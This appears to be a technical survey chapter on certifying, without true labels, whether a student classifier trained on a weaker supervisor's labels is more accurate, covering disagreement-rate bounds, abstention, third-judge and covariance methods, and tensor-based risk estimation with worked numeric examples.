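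The web-page example from the previous section has the same difficulty, but less symmetrically. A perfect student disagrees with 40 of the supervisor's 100 "course" labels and 140 of its 900 "other" labels. For the course class, the margin is only 0.2, so the theorem's bound is 0.4/0.2, or 200%. The overall bound e_S ≤ D gives 18%, which again equals the supervisor's error rate.

If only 40 of the supervisor's 100 "course" labels were right, there would be no bound, because a perfect student would reject most of those labels and the margin would be negative. The supervisor would still be weakly useful in Blum and Mitchell's sense, since 40% is well above the 20% of all pages that are course pages. A student can therefore learn from a supervisor that is too weak to certify it this way.

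### What abstention buys

The theorem is more useful when the classifiers may decline to answer. Dasgupta and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the student rarely answers. Suppose the supervisor is always right, and the student answers only one case in 1,000 but is also always right when it does. If the student had to guess on the rest, it would be right on 50.05% of cases. Even with a million cases, an observer could not reliably tell this from pure guessing. But the student gave about 1,000 real answers in those million cases, and all of them agreed with the supervisor. If half of them fall under each label, the theorem bounds the student's error rate on the cases it answers at 7.6%.

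When the student can abstain, the certificate covers only the cases it answers. To bound total error, Dasgupta and colleagues count each abstention as a random guess among the k classes, which is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k. If a student answers 80% of cases in a two-class problem with an error rate of at most 10%, and abstains on the rest, its total error rate is at most 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, apart from sampling error. They also note that the student could defer to the other classifier when it has no opinion, and guess only if both abstain.

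Letting the supervisor W abstain is more useful for certifying a strong student S. The bound uses only the cases W answers, but it limits S's error rate on every case S answers, including those where W abstains. W looks only at its own evidence, x1, when deciding whether to abstain. If x1 and the student's evidence, x2, are conditionally independent given the class, the cases W answers within a class are therefore a random sample of that class with respect to x2.

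Suppose the earlier supervisor, which is wrong on 30% of cases, can tell when it has good evidence. It is confident about 4,000 of 20,000 cases, half under each label, and is wrong on 2% of those 4,000. It is wrong on 37% of the others, which makes 30% overall. A perfect student would disagree with 2% of the confident labels. With the same sampling allowance as before, the theorem bounds the student's error rate at about 6% in each class, down from 75%.

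This also shows that the student is more accurate than the supervisor. When the supervisor cannot abstain, it disagrees with the student on 30% of the 20,000 cases, and in a two-class problem one of them must be wrong in every disagreement. If the student is wrong on at most 6% of cases, the supervisor must be wrong on at least about 24%, subject to the sampling error in D. The counts could not show which classifier was better until W's labels were divided into two levels of confidence.

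The gain depends on the supervisor's confidence being unrelated to how hard a case is for the student, but some cases are hard for both. For example, a page with little text may also have few links pointing to it. Suppose the supervisor is confident about 20% of cases, and the student is wrong on 2% of those and 20% of the rest. If the supervisor is also wrong on about 2% of the confident cases and their errors there are independent, they disagree on about 4% of them. The theorem then gives a bound of about 8%, but the student's actual error rate over all cases is 16.4%.

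## From low error to proof of improvement

Suppose a student and its supervisor disagree on 26% of new cases, and the conditions of the previous section hold. Then each is wrong on at most 26% of cases. Because this limit is the same for both, it cannot show which is more accurate.

An exact formula for D has the same problem. Assume that the views are conditionally independent and that each classifier errs equally often in both classes. The previous section's formula for disagreement within one class then holds for all cases together:

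D = e_S + e_W − 2e_S·e_W.

Swapping e_S and e_W does not change the right-hand side. The table shows 1,000 cases with error rates of 10% and 20%, in either order.

| | Student 10%, supervisor 20% | Student 20%, supervisor 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 720 |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 180 | 80 |
| Only the student wrong | 80 | 180 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Disagreements | 260 | 260 |

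Many other pairs of error rates also give 26%. The formula is equivalent to

(1 − 2e_S)(1 − 2e_W) = 1 − 2D,

where 1 − 2e is a classifier's accuracy minus its error rate. This margin is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. The disagreement rate fixes only the product of the two margins, which is 0.48 here. Both classifiers could be wrong on 15.4% of cases, or one could be perfect and the other wrong on 26%.

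### Three numbers and five unknowns

Besides counting disagreements, an observer can count the cases with each of the four combinations of the two labels. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent. If the two classes are equally common, the extra detail doesn't help, because the observer would see the same counts in both columns of the table: 370 cases that both classifiers label positive, 370 that both label negative, and 130 disagreements of each kind.

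Comparing the shares of cases that the student and supervisor label positive seems to help show which is more accurate if only 20% of cases are positive. There are then more negatives to mislabel than positives, so errors push a classifier's share of positive labels up towards one half, and the more accurate classifier has the share further from one half. For example, a student that is wrong on 10% of cases labels 26% of them positive, while a supervisor that is wrong on 20% labels 32% positive.

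This reasoning assumes that each classifier errs equally often in both classes. In the example, both classifiers call 160 of 1,000 cases positive, the student alone calls another 100 positive, and the supervisor alone calls another 160 positive. Without the assumption, these counts fit either a perfect supervisor and a student that misses half of the positives, or a perfect student and a supervisor that misses 38% of them.

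In general there are five unknowns: the share of positives and two error rates for each classifier. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two imperfect diagnostic tests. Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues (2011), in *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence*, count three equations for five parameters and point out that the equations can be solved if some parameters are fixed in advance. *Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification*, a genetics paper, cites this shortage of equations to explain why comparing two methods usually takes a gold standard. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, note that two views are not enough to recover the error exactly, though they probably allow upper bounds. The theorem of Dasgupta and colleagues gives such an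 upper bound.

The previous section's proof of improvement needed no known error rate because the supervisor marked some of its labels as confident. The supervisor therefore has four possible outputs, which give the observer seven independent numbers, but there are nine unknowns. These numbers are too few for an exact answer, but they can narrow the range a great deal. Since e_W is at least D − e_S, the student is better than the supervisor whenever the upper limit on e_S is below half of D.

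### When we know the supervisor's error rate

Return to the case where errors are equally common in both classes, and suppose we know e_W. If the student is right about a case, the two disagree with probability e_W. If the student is wrong, they disagree with probability 1 − e_W. Hence

D = e_W + e_S(1 − 2e_W), and so e_S = (D − e_W)/(1 − 2e_W),

as long as e_W is below one half. For a supervisor that is wrong on 20% of cases, D = 26% gives e_S = 6/60, or 10%.

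Setting e_S below e_W in this formula shows that the student is better exactly when

D < 2e_W(1 − e_W).

For e_W = 20%, the threshold is 32%, which is how often the supervisor would disagree with an independent classifier of the same accuracy.

| Disagreement rate | Student's error rate if e_W = 20% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 23% | 5% |
| 26% | 10% |
| 32% | 20% |
| 38% | 30% |

If errors are independent, then, less disagreement means a better student. A student can only improve on its supervisor by disagreeing with it, but even a perfect student disagrees only on the 20% of cases the supervisor gets wrong. Any disagreement above 20% comes from the student's own mistakes.

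If D is clearly below 20%, the formula gives a negative error rate, so one of the assumptions is false. The student has probably copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which puts those students in this range.

We don't need the exact value of e_W to rank the two. The product of the margins is fixed, so the student is better exactly when the supervisor's error rate is above the point at which the two would tie:

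e_W > (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2.

For D = 26%, the student's and supervisor's error rates tie at 15.4%. Anyone who is sure that the supervisor is wrong more often than that can conclude that the student is better. A proof of improvement therefore needs evidence that the supervisor is wrong often enough, and a later section covers what it takes to get this evidence.

D indicates improvement when it lies between e_W and the threshold 2e_W(1 − e_W), a range of width e_W(1 − 2e_W). The range is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, for a supervisor that is wrong on 25% of cases. For supervisors that are wrong on 5% or 45% of cases, it is only 4.5 points wide. The closer D is to the threshold, the more unlabelled cases we need to show that it is below it. If the threshold is 32% and the observed D is 26%, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence with about 420 cases. If the observed D is 31%, we need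 about 15,000.

### Supervisors that favour one class

The formula for D holds if at least one of the two classifiers errs equally often in both classes. If neither does, a useless student can meet the threshold. For example, the supervisor that reads links to web pages misclassifies 18% of the pages. The student that calls every page "other" misclassifies 20%, but it disagrees with the supervisor on only 10%, far below the threshold of 29.5%. Conditional independence still holds, because the student's answer never varies.

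The solution is to use the supervisor's error rate in each class, which is 70% for course pages and 5% for the others. This leaves three unknowns for the three observed numbers. Suppose a different student gives the label "course" to 56 of the 100 pages that the supervisor calls "course" and to 164 of the other 900.

1. Find the share p of course pages. The supervisor labels 30% of course pages and 5% of other pages as "course", and 10% of all pages. So 0.3p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.1, which gives p = 20%.
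2. Work out what the supervisor's labels contain. Its 100 "course" labels cover 60 course pages and 40 others. Its 900 "other" labels cover 140 course pages and 760 others.
3. Let x be the share of course pages that the student labels "course", and y the share of other pages that it labels "course". Under conditional independence, 60x + 40y = 56 and 140x + 760y = 164. The solution is x = 90% and y = 5%.

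This student misses 20 course pages and mislabels 40 other pages, so its error rate is 6%. For the student that always answers "other", the same equations give x = y = 0 and an error rate of 20%, which is correct.

Error rates measured in one place may not apply in another. Speybroeck and colleagues asked experts how well each malaria test performs and initially assumed that microscopy detects at least 70% of infections. The data from Vietnam contradicted their assumptions, and they had to lower this minimum to 40%. They noticed the conflict partly because they had three test results for each person in that survey. With two classifiers, a wrong value of e_W can easily give a believable result. If the supervisor in the earlier example is wrong on 12% of cases rather than 20%, D = 26% means that the student is wrong on 18%, which makes it worse than the supervisor instead of better.

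### Using agreement among human supervisors

If several people label the same cases, their agreement rate limits how accurate they can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. The probability that two annotators are both right is then at least the product of their accuracies. They agree whenever both are right, so if they are equally accurate, their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate.

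Suppose two annotators are each wrong on 20% of cases, independently. They agree on 68% of cases, so their accuracy is at most √0.68, or 82.5%, and each is wrong on at least 17.5%. A student with D = 26% would tie with an annotator who is wrong on 15.4% of cases, so the student is better than either of these two. If the annotators also shared some mistakes, they would agree more often, and the limit on their accuracy would be higher and less useful, but it would still hold.

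Xu and colleagues use a test that does not rely on the formula for D. They take the model's rate of agreement with a reference label as a lower limit on the model's accuracy. For two classes, this is valid if the model is right at least half the time when the reference is wrong. A single annotator is a poor reference, because even a perfect model would agree with our annotators only 80% of the time, which is less than the 82.5% it has to beat. Xu and colleagues therefore combine the labels of several annotators, for example by majority vote.

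With five such annotators, the majority is right on 94.2% of cases. The upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy is 86.3%, which is higher than 82.5% because the formula also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. A student that is independently wrong on 5% of cases agrees with the majority on 89.8%, so it passes. About 5,000 cases are enough for 95% confidence.

Xu and colleagues applied the test to sentiment classification and to natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They concluded that, under their assumptions, several existing models were more accurate than the average annotator. The assumption about the model is the more doubtful one, since a model trained on human labels may repeat the mistakes that most annotators share. The test also does not show that the student is more accurate than the majority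 label, which the student was often trained on.

### When more disagreement means more improvement

For students that predict numbers, there is a theorem that seems to contradict the threshold. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure disagreement by the misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. They prove that

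student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where both errors are mean squared errors. The more the student disagrees with its supervisor, the more it must have improved.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the student must be able to represent the true function. Second, the set of functions the student can represent must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. Third, the student must be the best fit to the supervisor's labels within that set.

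The proof is geometric and treats the supervisor, the student and the truth as three points. The student is the point in the convex set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. The angle at the student is therefore at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the student can only approximate the truth, or has limited data, the result still holds, with additional error terms.

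*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classifiers that output probabilities. It measures error by cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the true label a low probability, and misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs. A lower cross-entropy means better probabilities overall, but not necessarily fewer wrong labels.

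The two readings of disagreement differ because they make opposite assumptions about the student's mistakes. For two labels, let c again be the share of cases on which only the student is wrong. Then

e_W − e_S = D − 2c.

If the student makes no new mistakes and only repeats some of the supervisor's, c is zero and the improvement equals D. This case is closest to the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. If the errors are independent, c grows with the student's error rate.

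Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of cases. A student that copies it exactly has D = 0 and is also wrong on 20%. As the student corrects inherited mistakes, D rises to 20%, where the student is perfect. Beyond that point, more disagreement means the student is making more mistakes of its own. If its errors are independent of the supervisor's, the student is back to the supervisor's error rate when D reaches 32%. Charikar and colleagues point out that in Burns and colleagues' experiments, students improved more when they disagreed more. Those students read the same text as their supervisors, so one would expect them to inherit mistakes.

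### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Unlabelled data can be compatible with opposite verdicts if we assume neither independence nor that the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai prove this with the pair of worlds mentioned in the first section. In both worlds, u, z and v are independent fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student is a least-squares fit that can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth is u/2 + v in one world and −(u/2 + v) in the other.

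| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Verdict | Student worse by 1 | Student better by 3 |

The student always leaves out the v in its supervisor's labels. This v is correct in the first world and a mistake in the second. An observer without true labels sees the same inputs, supervisor and student in both worlds, so any procedure the observer uses must return "better" with the same probability q in each. The procedure is wrong with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second, so in at least one world it is wrong with probability at least one half.

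In this example, the supervisor's error differs between the worlds, so knowing it would settle the question. Li and Cai give another example in which the supervisor's mean squared error is 5 in both worlds. The supervisor's label is u, and the truth is u + v + 2z in one world and u + v − 2z in the other. The student can only output multiples of u − v + 2z, and the best fit to the labels is (u − v + 2z)/6, which includes some z that was not in the labels. As a result, the student is slightly better than the supervisor in the first world, with an error of 4.83, and much worse in the second, with an error of 7.5. Even if an observer knows both the supervisor's error and how well the best possible student would do, the worst-case chance of a wrong verdict is still at least one half.

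These examples are consistent with the threshold for D because the student's errors in them are far from independent of the supervisor's. For squared error,

misfit = supervisor's error + student's error − 2 × (average product of their errors).

If the errors were uncorrelated, the last term would be zero, and the student would be better exactly when the misfit was less than twice the supervisor's error. In the second example, the misfit is 5/6 and the supervisor's error is 5, so uncorrelated errors would give the student an error of about −4.2, which is impossible. Independence therefore rules out both worlds. The certificate needs independence and a known supervisor error, because neither alone is enough to rank the classifiers. The table at the start of this section shows this for independence, and Li and Cai's second example shows it for a known supervisor error.

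Other assumptions can also make up for missing labels. For the least-squares student,

improvement = misfit − 2 × (average of truth × (supervisor − student)).

Everything here except the final average can be computed without true labels. If the student can represent the truth, this average is zero and the improvement equals the misfit, as in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. Li and Cai's bounds also imply that the student is certain to be better than the supervisor if the part of the truth it cannot represent has a root-mean-square size less than half that of the difference between student and supervisor. In the first example, this difference is v, and the truth contains just as much v, so the condition fails.

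Knowing how the supervisor was trained can help too. If it was fitted to the truth by least squares on known features, an observer can work out from its labels the part of the truth that those features capture. Li and Cai show that this determines the improvement if and only if the student's predictions contain nothing from the hidden part. In their second example, z is hidden and the student's predictions contain z/3, so the improvement is not determined. With three or more supervisors, a further assumption about how their errors relate leaves only one unknown number in deciding how to weight them, but it does not determine whether the student improves on its labels.

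### How many clean labels settle the question

Because only one average is unknown, a modest number of true labels can be enough to estimate it. Li and Cai show that the number needed grows with the variance of the noise in those labels and with the inverse square of the improvement. In one family of examples, with a noise variance of 1 and an improvement or loss of 0.5, their formulas imply that 44 labels are enough to reach a correct verdict with 95% probability, and that no method could do so with fewer than 13. If the improvement or loss is 0.1, these numbers rise to about 1,080 and 320.

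Judging more supervisors together takes more labels only if the questions about them differ. In Li and Cai's simulations, getting every verdict right 90% of the time took about 100 to 110 labels when the question was the same for every supervisor, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the questions were unrelated, it took 175 labels for 2 supervisors and 749 for 256.

To compare the accuracy of two classifiers, we should label the cases on which they disagree. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cases on which they agree cancel out in the comparison. The researchers compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 cases. The pairs disagreed on about 55 cases on average, so about 55 labels would show which classifier was more accurate on the batch.

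Labelling a sample of the disagreements is enough to rank the two classifiers by accuracy on future cases. If they disagree on 26% of cases and their error rates are 10% and 20%, the better one is right in 69% of the disagreements. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 40 labelled disagreements would show with 95% confidence that it is right in more than half. If we labelled cases at random, about three quarters of the labels would go to cases where the two agree, which don't help rank them. This test does not assume that the classifiers' errors are independent.

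The shortcut works for accuracy but not for every measure. The F1 score, which is common when positives are rare, combines the share of positives that a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give an example with ten cases, four of them positive. Two classifiers both label three cases positive and four negative. The first labels the remaining three positive and is right about one. The second labels them negative and is right about two, so it is more accurate by one case. If the other three positives are among the cases that both classifiers labeled negative, the first has the higher F1 score, at 0.2 against 0. If they are the three cases that both labeled positive, the second scores higher, at 0.86 against 0.8.

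Disagreements may also be the hardest cases to label, as in the physics tests described earlier. Each new student will also need new labels, because it will disagree with the supervisor on different cases. An estimate of e_W, however, can be reused for every student of the same supervisor as long as the population of cases stays the same.

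## Adding a third judge with its own evidence

A third classifier can show which of two classifiers is better, which counting the disagreements between those two cannot do. This third classifier, the judge T, has its own view, x3. For web pages, x3 might be the dates of visits, since course pages are busiest during term.

T does not have to be very accurate. Suppose the student and the supervisor are wrong on 10% and 20% of cases, in either order, and T is wrong on 30%, independently of both. T then disagrees with the more accurate of the two on 34% of cases and with the other on 38%, so its disagreement rates still show which one is more accurate.

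### Three disagreement rates give three error rates

Assume again that each classifier errs equally often in both classes, and that all three views are conditionally independent given the label. The product formula for margins then holds for every pair:

(1 − 2e_S)(1 − 2e_W) = 1 − 2D_SW
(1 − 2e_S)(1 − 2e_T) = 1 − 2D_ST
(1 − 2e_W)(1 − 2e_T) = 1 − 2D_WT.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the student's margin:

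(1 − 2e_S)² = (1 − 2D_SW)(1 − 2D_ST) / (1 − 2D_WT).

Suppose the three disagreement rates are 26%, 34% and 38%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the student's margin is 0.8 and its error rate is 10%. Exchanging the roles gives error rates of 20% for the supervisor and 30% for the judge.

The margin could also be −0.8, since the square of −0.8 is also 0.64. This is the label swap again, and it would make the three error rates 90%, 80% and 70%. The three margins can only change sign together, so knowing that any one of the classifiers is better than chance is enough to rule out the swap.

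The formula is sensitive to sampling error because it divides by a number that is small when T is poor. With 10,000 fresh cases, all three disagreement rates are within about 1.5 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. This puts the student's error rate between 3.7% and 15.4%. If T were wrong on only 10% of cases, the range would shrink to between 6.3% and 13.4%. If T were guessing, the formula would divide zero by zero.

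### Ranking a student that has copied its supervisor

The student learned from the supervisor's labels, so independence between these two is the hardest assumption to defend. A ranking does not need it. With two labels, the disagreement rate of any pair is the sum of their error rates minus twice the share of cases on which both are wrong. That share is the product of the error rates plus κ. Writing this out for S and T and for W and T, then subtracting, gives

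D_ST − D_WT = (e_S − e_W)(1 − 2e_T) − 2(κ_ST − κ_WT).

This equation is exact, whether or not the errors are independent or equally common in both classes. It does not contain D_SW or κ_SW. If T is better than chance and κ_ST equals κ_WT, the student is better than the supervisor exactly when T disagrees with the student less often than with the supervisor.

Suppose the student has copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. In 1,000 cases, both are wrong on 80, only the supervisor on 120 and only the student on 20. The error rates are still 10% and 20%, but the two now disagree on 14% of cases. The three-judge formula would put the student's error rate at 1% instead of 10%. But if T's errors are unrelated to those of the other two, T still disagrees with the student on 34% of cases and with the supervisor on 38%, which correctly ranks the student as more accurate.

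Only the cases where student and supervisor disagree affect whether T agrees more often with one than the other. Where they agree, T disagrees with both or with neither, so these cases cancel. Where they disagree, T must agree with one of them. In this example, the student is right in 86% of the disputes, and T agrees with it in 64%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 75 disputes, drawn from roughly 525 unlabelled cases, would show with 95% confidence that T agrees with the student more often than with the supervisor. With true labels, about 12 disputes would be enough to show that the student is right more often, but T's judgments cost almost nothing.

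A third judge that is related to the student will agree with it too often. Suppose the student has an error rate of 20% and the supervisor 10%. An unrelated T with an error rate of 30% would disagree with the student on 38% of cases and with the supervisor on 34%. If T and the student are both wrong on 9% of cases, instead of the 6% that independence predicts, T disagrees with the student on only 32%, and the student looks better than the supervisor. An excess of two percentage points would be enough to produce a tie. If T were wrong on only 10% of cases, a tie would require an excess of four points.

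Such a relation is likely if T and the student are both language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. T can be related to both classifiers without harm if its covariances with them are equal, but a judge built from the same base model as the student will probably resemble the student more.

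The covariances can also differ when the views are conditionally independent, if T errs more often in one class than the other. The supervisor from the earlier sections misses 70% of course pages and mislabels 5% of the others, for an error rate of 18%. The useless student that calls every page "other" has an error rate of 20%. If T misses 60% of course pages and mislabels 10% of the others, it disagrees with the student on 16% of pages and with the supervisor on 20.4%, so the student is wrongly ranked above the supervisor. A judge trained on this supervisor's labels could easily have the same bias towards "other". If T errs equally often in both classes, conditional independence makes both covariances zero and the ranking is correct.

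### Classifiers that favour one class

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this problem by working with covariances between labels. Score a positive label as +1 and a negative one as −1. The covariance of two classifiers is the average product of their labels minus the product of their average labels. Under conditional independence,

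covariance of S and T = 4p(1 − p) · J_S · J_T,

where p is the share of positives and J is one minus the sum of a classifier's error rates in the two classes. A supervisor's J also determined whether a student could learn from it in Blum and Mitchell's theorem.

The student that labels everything "other" has J = 0, so its covariance with T is zero. The supervisor has J = 0.25, and its covariance with the same lopsided T is 0.048. T's bias toward one class no longer affects the ranking, because J_T is a factor in both covariances. The ranking also holds if the student and supervisor share mistakes, as long as each is conditionally independent of T.

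This ranks them by balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes. If one class is rare, the classifier with the lower balanced error may still make more mistakes overall. Three classifiers give just enough information to find the ordinary error rates. Their labels can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent shares, and there are seven unknowns: p and two error rates for each classifier. If the student and supervisor are also conditionally independent of each other, and all three classifiers are jointly conditionally independent, Jaffe and colleagues solve for the unknowns as follows.

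1. Use the three pairwise covariances to find each classifier's J, multiplied by √(4p(1 − p)). This is the same calculation as in the three-judge formula.
2. Compute the triple covariance, which is the average product of the three labels after subtracting each classifier's mean. It equals 4p(1 − p) · 2(1 − 2p) · J_S · J_W · J_T.
3. Divide it by the product of the three numbers from step 1. The result, 2(1 − 2p)/√(4p(1 − p)), depends only on p. A value of 1.5, for example, means that 20% of cases are positive.
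4. Combine p and J with each classifier's share of positive labels to find its two error rates.

Jaffe and colleagues resolve the label swap by assuming that more than half of the classifiers are better than random. They prove that the error of the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled cases. No method could estimate p at a faster rate, even from true labels. In simulations with ten classifiers that erred independently, the error in the estimates of p shrank at this rate.

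On real data, they tested the related question of whether the estimated error rates help combine several classifiers into a better one. Ten classifiers each learned a task from 200 examples, such as distinguishing gamma rays from background noise in a set of 19,000 recordings. Weighting their votes by the estimates raised balanced accuracy by about two percentage points over an earlier spectral method, and both methods beat a majority vote. The estimates were therefore useful even though the classifiers' errors were not fully independent, but a certificate requires more precise error rates than good voting weights do.

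With more than two classes, one can treat each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative. This gives each class's share and how often each classifier recognises that class, which is enough to compute the overall error rate. Jaffe and colleagues prove that, in general, one cannot work out which wrong labels a classifier gives from the averages and pairwise covariances of such two-way splits.

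### Steinhardt and Liang's theorem

Steinhardt and Liang recover the wrong labels too, by using all three views at once. Their theorem also covers losses, which measure how bad a prediction is, not just whether it is right. They wanted to estimate a model's risk (its average loss) on data that may differ greatly from its training data.

Their three-view assumption has two parts. The input splits into three views that are conditionally independent given the label, and the loss splits in a matching way:

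L = A(x) − f₁(x1, y) − f₂(x2, y) − f₃(x3, y).

Here f_v(x_v, y) is the score that view v gives to label y. We can compute A without the true label. For example, a model could have one neural network for each view, add up their scores and turn the totals into probabilities.

The unknowns are the share π_j of each class j and a table M_v for each view. The entry M_v(i, j) is the average score that view v gives to label i when the true class is j. If a classifier scores its chosen label 1 and all others 0, the table shows how often it gives each label to each class. The three views can therefore also be three separate classifiers, such as S, W and T. Given these unknowns, the risk is

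average of A − Σ_j π_j [M₁(j, j) + M₂(j, j) + M₃(j, j)].

Conditional independence provides the moment equations, which connect the unknowns to averages that an observer can measure without labels:

- The average score that view v gives to label i is Σ_j π_j M_v(i, j).
- The average product of two views' scores, for labels i and i′, is Σ_j π_j M_v(i, j) M_w(i′, j).
- The average product of all three views' scores is Σ_j π_j M₁(i, j) M₂(i′, j) M₃(i″, j).

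With k classes, the products of three scores fill a k × k × k table, or tensor. Tensor decomposition splits it into k terms, one for each class, and each term is a product of three lists of numbers, one for each view. If the classes differ enough in every view, only one such decomposition exists. With two views, the table is a matrix, which usually has many such decompositions. Steinhardt and Liang therefore say that two views cannot identify the risk exactly.

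The decomposition does not determine which class is which, so a label swap remains possible. Steinhardt and Liang therefore compute the "optimistic risk", the lowest risk over all ways of naming the classes. It equals the true risk if the model's scores match the right classes on average, which a certificate would have to establish separately.

To estimate the tables and class shares to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the method needs

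m = poly(k, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) · log(2/δ)/ε²

unlabelled cases, where poly stands for some polynomial. Halving ε takes four times as many cases. The other terms describe the difficulty of the problem:

- k is the number of classes. In practice, the number of cases needed grows roughly with its cube.
- π_min is the share of the rarest class. If it is small, the sample contains few examples of that class.
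- τ is the average size of the squared scores. Larger scores make the averages noisier.
- λ measures how well the weakest view separates the classes, using the smallest singular value of its table. For a two-class judge that errs equally often in both classes, this is its margin, 1 − 2e. A judge that guesses has λ = 0, so no amount of data is enough.

The model's parameter count and the similarity between training and test data do not matter. But the theorem does not specify the polynomial, so a researcher cannot use it to calculate how many cases a 95% certificate needs.

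Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits that they altered to satisfy the assumption. To make each image, they picked a digit from 0 to 9, drew three random images of it, and took every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then dimmed the pixels of 10,000 test images according to their distance from the centre. The estimates were close to the true risk at each of several strengths of dimming. They compared these estimates with two simpler ones, one calculated as if the test images were like the training images and one calculated as if the model's own confidence were accurate.

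They also used the estimated risk to retrain the model without new labels. The retrained model did worse than the original under slight dimming but much better under strong dimming, where it came close to a model trained on labelled images from the test distribution. Starting from a model trained on only 300 labelled images generally worked too, but the results varied more.

The views in these experiments are independent by construction, so the experiments test the calculation but not the independence assumption. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They relax it by allowing the views to be independent given a finer category than the label, as a later section explains. They leave open whether the risk can be estimated when the views are only roughly independent.

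### Estimates for classifiers that share errors

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) tested the three-judge formula on real classifiers in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. The classifiers came from NELL, a system that learns facts by reading web pages, and they decided whether a phrase belonged to a category, such as whether "Monongahela" is a river. One used the adjectives that appear with the phrase, one the verbs, one the surrounding words and one the phrase's spelling. The researchers checked the estimates against about 20,000 labelled phrases for each of 15 categories.

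For three of the classifiers, the formula gave estimates that were off from the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were below zero or above 50%. Platanios and colleagues concluded that the classifiers did not err independently. By their measure, two classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

But that ratio does not prove that the views were dependent given the label, because mistakes concentrated in one class also raise it. If 5% of phrases are rivers, and two classifiers independently miss half of them and make no other mistakes, the ratio is 20. The formula may therefore have failed partly because it assumes that errors are equally common in both classes. The method of Jaffe and colleagues does not make this assumption.

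Platanios and colleagues then dropped the strict requirement that errors be independent. For N classifiers, they treated the error rate of every classifier and the joint error rate of every group as unknown. There are 2^N − 1 unknowns but only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates, so many solutions fit. They chose the one in which the errors are closest to independent. With all four classifiers, the estimates' average miss fell to 0.5 points, and the estimates ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories.

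They also tested eight classifiers that used brain scans to tell which of two story passages a person was reading. The average miss was 4.4 points with all eight classifiers and 11 points with only four.

The most independent solution is a reasonable guess, but it may not be the true one. Classifiers that share many mistakes agree more often, so the method will tend to overestimate their accuracy. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016), in a second paper called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the example of ten people answering a political question. If the eight who agree all belong to the same party, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's basic model does not account for this, because it assumes that each classifier errs independently, with the same probability in both classes. Even so, its estimates were closer to the true error rates than those of the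 2014 method on both the NELL and the brain data.

Known relations between categories are another kind of evidence. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a third paper with the same main title, combine such rules with agreement among classifiers. On seven mutually exclusive NELL categories, their estimates deviated from the true error rates by 0.15, apparently summed over six classifiers. The 2014 method, which had succeeded on earlier data, scored 0.26 on these categories, slightly worse than the 0.24 from treating the majority vote as the truth.

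### Grading a finite test

In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) estimates how well three judges did on one test, not how well they would do on future cases. He assumes that their errors on this test are exactly uncorrelated within each class, both in pairs and as a trio. The observed shares of the eight label combinations then give a set of polynomial equations with exactly two solutions, the true one and the same solution with the two labels swapped. He chooses the one with the higher total accuracy.

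In an experiment with US census records, small neural networks predicted whether a person had a job. Each saw three of 13 features, and no two networks shared a feature or a training record. Corrada-Emmanuel published the full counts for one test of 20,000 records, which make it possible to compare several methods. The table gives error rates computed from these counts.

| Network | True error rate | Algebraic evaluation | Simple three-judge formula | Majority vote taken as truth |
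|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Second | 30.7% | 30.7% | 30.2% | 21.3% |
| Third | 29.1% | 28.4% | 29.1% | 20.4% |

Both methods that rely on independence come within a percentage point of the true values. Treating the majority vote as correct overstates the accuracy of the two weaker networks by about nine points, because they often outvote the best one. The simple formula does well here even though the first network misclassified half of the people without a job and only a tenth of those with one. The other two networks had more similar error rates in the two classes, which kept the covariances small.

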